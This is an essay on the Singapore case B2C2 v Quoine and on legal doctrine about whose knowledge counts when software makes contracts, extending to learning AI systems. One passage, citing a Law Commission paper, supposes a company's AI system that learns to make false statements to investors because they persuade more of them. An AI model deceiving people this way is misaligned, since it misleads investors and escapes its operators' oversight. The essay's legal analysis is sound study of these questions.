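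The trouble began six days earlier, when Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its own programs. That program, which placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers, could no longer receive prices from other exchanges. It stopped placing new orders, and the old ones gradually ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically placed orders for them to buy ether at the best available price.

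Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, wrote almost all of its trading software. The software normally worked out its price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It couldn't run without prices, so Boonen included a fallback price, which he first set very high, then lowered to 50 bitcoin and finally 10. When the real orders ran out, the software offered ether at the fallback price, and the customers' automatic orders accepted it. Boonen saw the trades the next morning and sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

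Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a unilateral mistake. A court may set aside a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew about the mistake. But nobody on either side knew about the trades as they took place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to consider, and at what time.

In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge, Simon Thorley, compared the trading software to a kitchen blender. He thought the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, who determined how the software would work, just as with a blender it is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. He found that the programmer, Boonen, had included the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had not believed that anyone who traded at that price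 must be making a mistake. The contracts therefore stood.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed. They relied on the software being deterministic, which they defined as always producing the same output from the same input. Since such a program does only what its programmer told it to do, they inferred the programmer's state of mind from its output. They refused to imagine the traders meeting face to face, because both sides had chosen to let software make their contracts.

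The majority extended the relevant period beyond the time of programming, up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise a trader could find out about a mistake, leave the software running and profit from it. They asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. They found that he had not, since he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". They also rejected Quoine's defence because the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

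Lord Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but would have let Quoine cancel the trades under the more flexible rules of equity. He thought the majority's test required Boonen to predict the future. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and Boonen's email showed what that was. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he thought people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious breakdown. His argument about fairness seems better, though the majority's rule makes it easier for traders to know that a completed trade will stand. The judges disagreed about whether actual or hypothetical human knowledge mattered, and neither side treated the software as a possible knower.

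### Programs that learn

Thorley expected the law to develop, especially for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The appeal judges' reasoning was about deterministic programs, but the important difference is how much the programmer's state of mind reveals about a trade, and that varies even among deterministic programs. The trader that adjusts its own limit is deterministic, because the same profits and losses would always lead it to the same limit, but its programmer chose 100 and may have no idea that the limit is now 91. A language model that always picks the most probable token would also be deterministic, and nobody wrote down what it will buy. In both cases the programmer's state of mind reveals much less than Boonen's did.

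The legal article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose state of mind counts when non-deterministic software makes a contract with no human taking part. In *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) criticize the Singapore case at length and treat the decision to rely on technology as its central point.

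The bodies that advise on English law recognise that learning systems are harder to predict, but they still look for knowledge in people. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) distinguishes systems that follow rules supplied by people from systems that learn. In one example, a company's AI system writes to investors and learns that false statements persuade more of them. Nobody at the company reads the messages. A criminal court would ask whether the company knew about the false statements or was reckless, not whether the system knew, and it might find nobody guilty. The Law Commission proposes no reforms in the paper, but it raises the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality, which would allow people to sue them. It says current systems may not be advanced enough for this.

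In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the Taskforce says that a chatbot's false statement could amount to deceit only if its developer or user intended it to be false or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that the person must have known enough about what the AI system would say. According to Bristows' *Agentic AI*, a recent American ruling, Amazon v Perplexity, concerned whether a company's AI agent had "accessed" Amazon's servers, so it was about who had performed an act, not who knew something.

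These rules don't settle whether software can know anything. The Singapore judges had to decide who should bear a loss, and software can't pay damages. Courts also treat people as knowing facts they were unaware of, if a reasonable person in their place would have known them. So a court's refusal to ascribe knowledge to a machine isn't evidence that the machine has none.

Hours before Boonen heard of the trades, B2C2's software knew, by Halpern and Moses's definition, that the market had thinned out. It had found too few real orders, which left its internal list of orders different from a normal day's and led it to offer ether at the fallback price. But nothing in that list showed what the buyers believed, so even a court willing to count the software's knowledge would not have found that it knew of their mistake.
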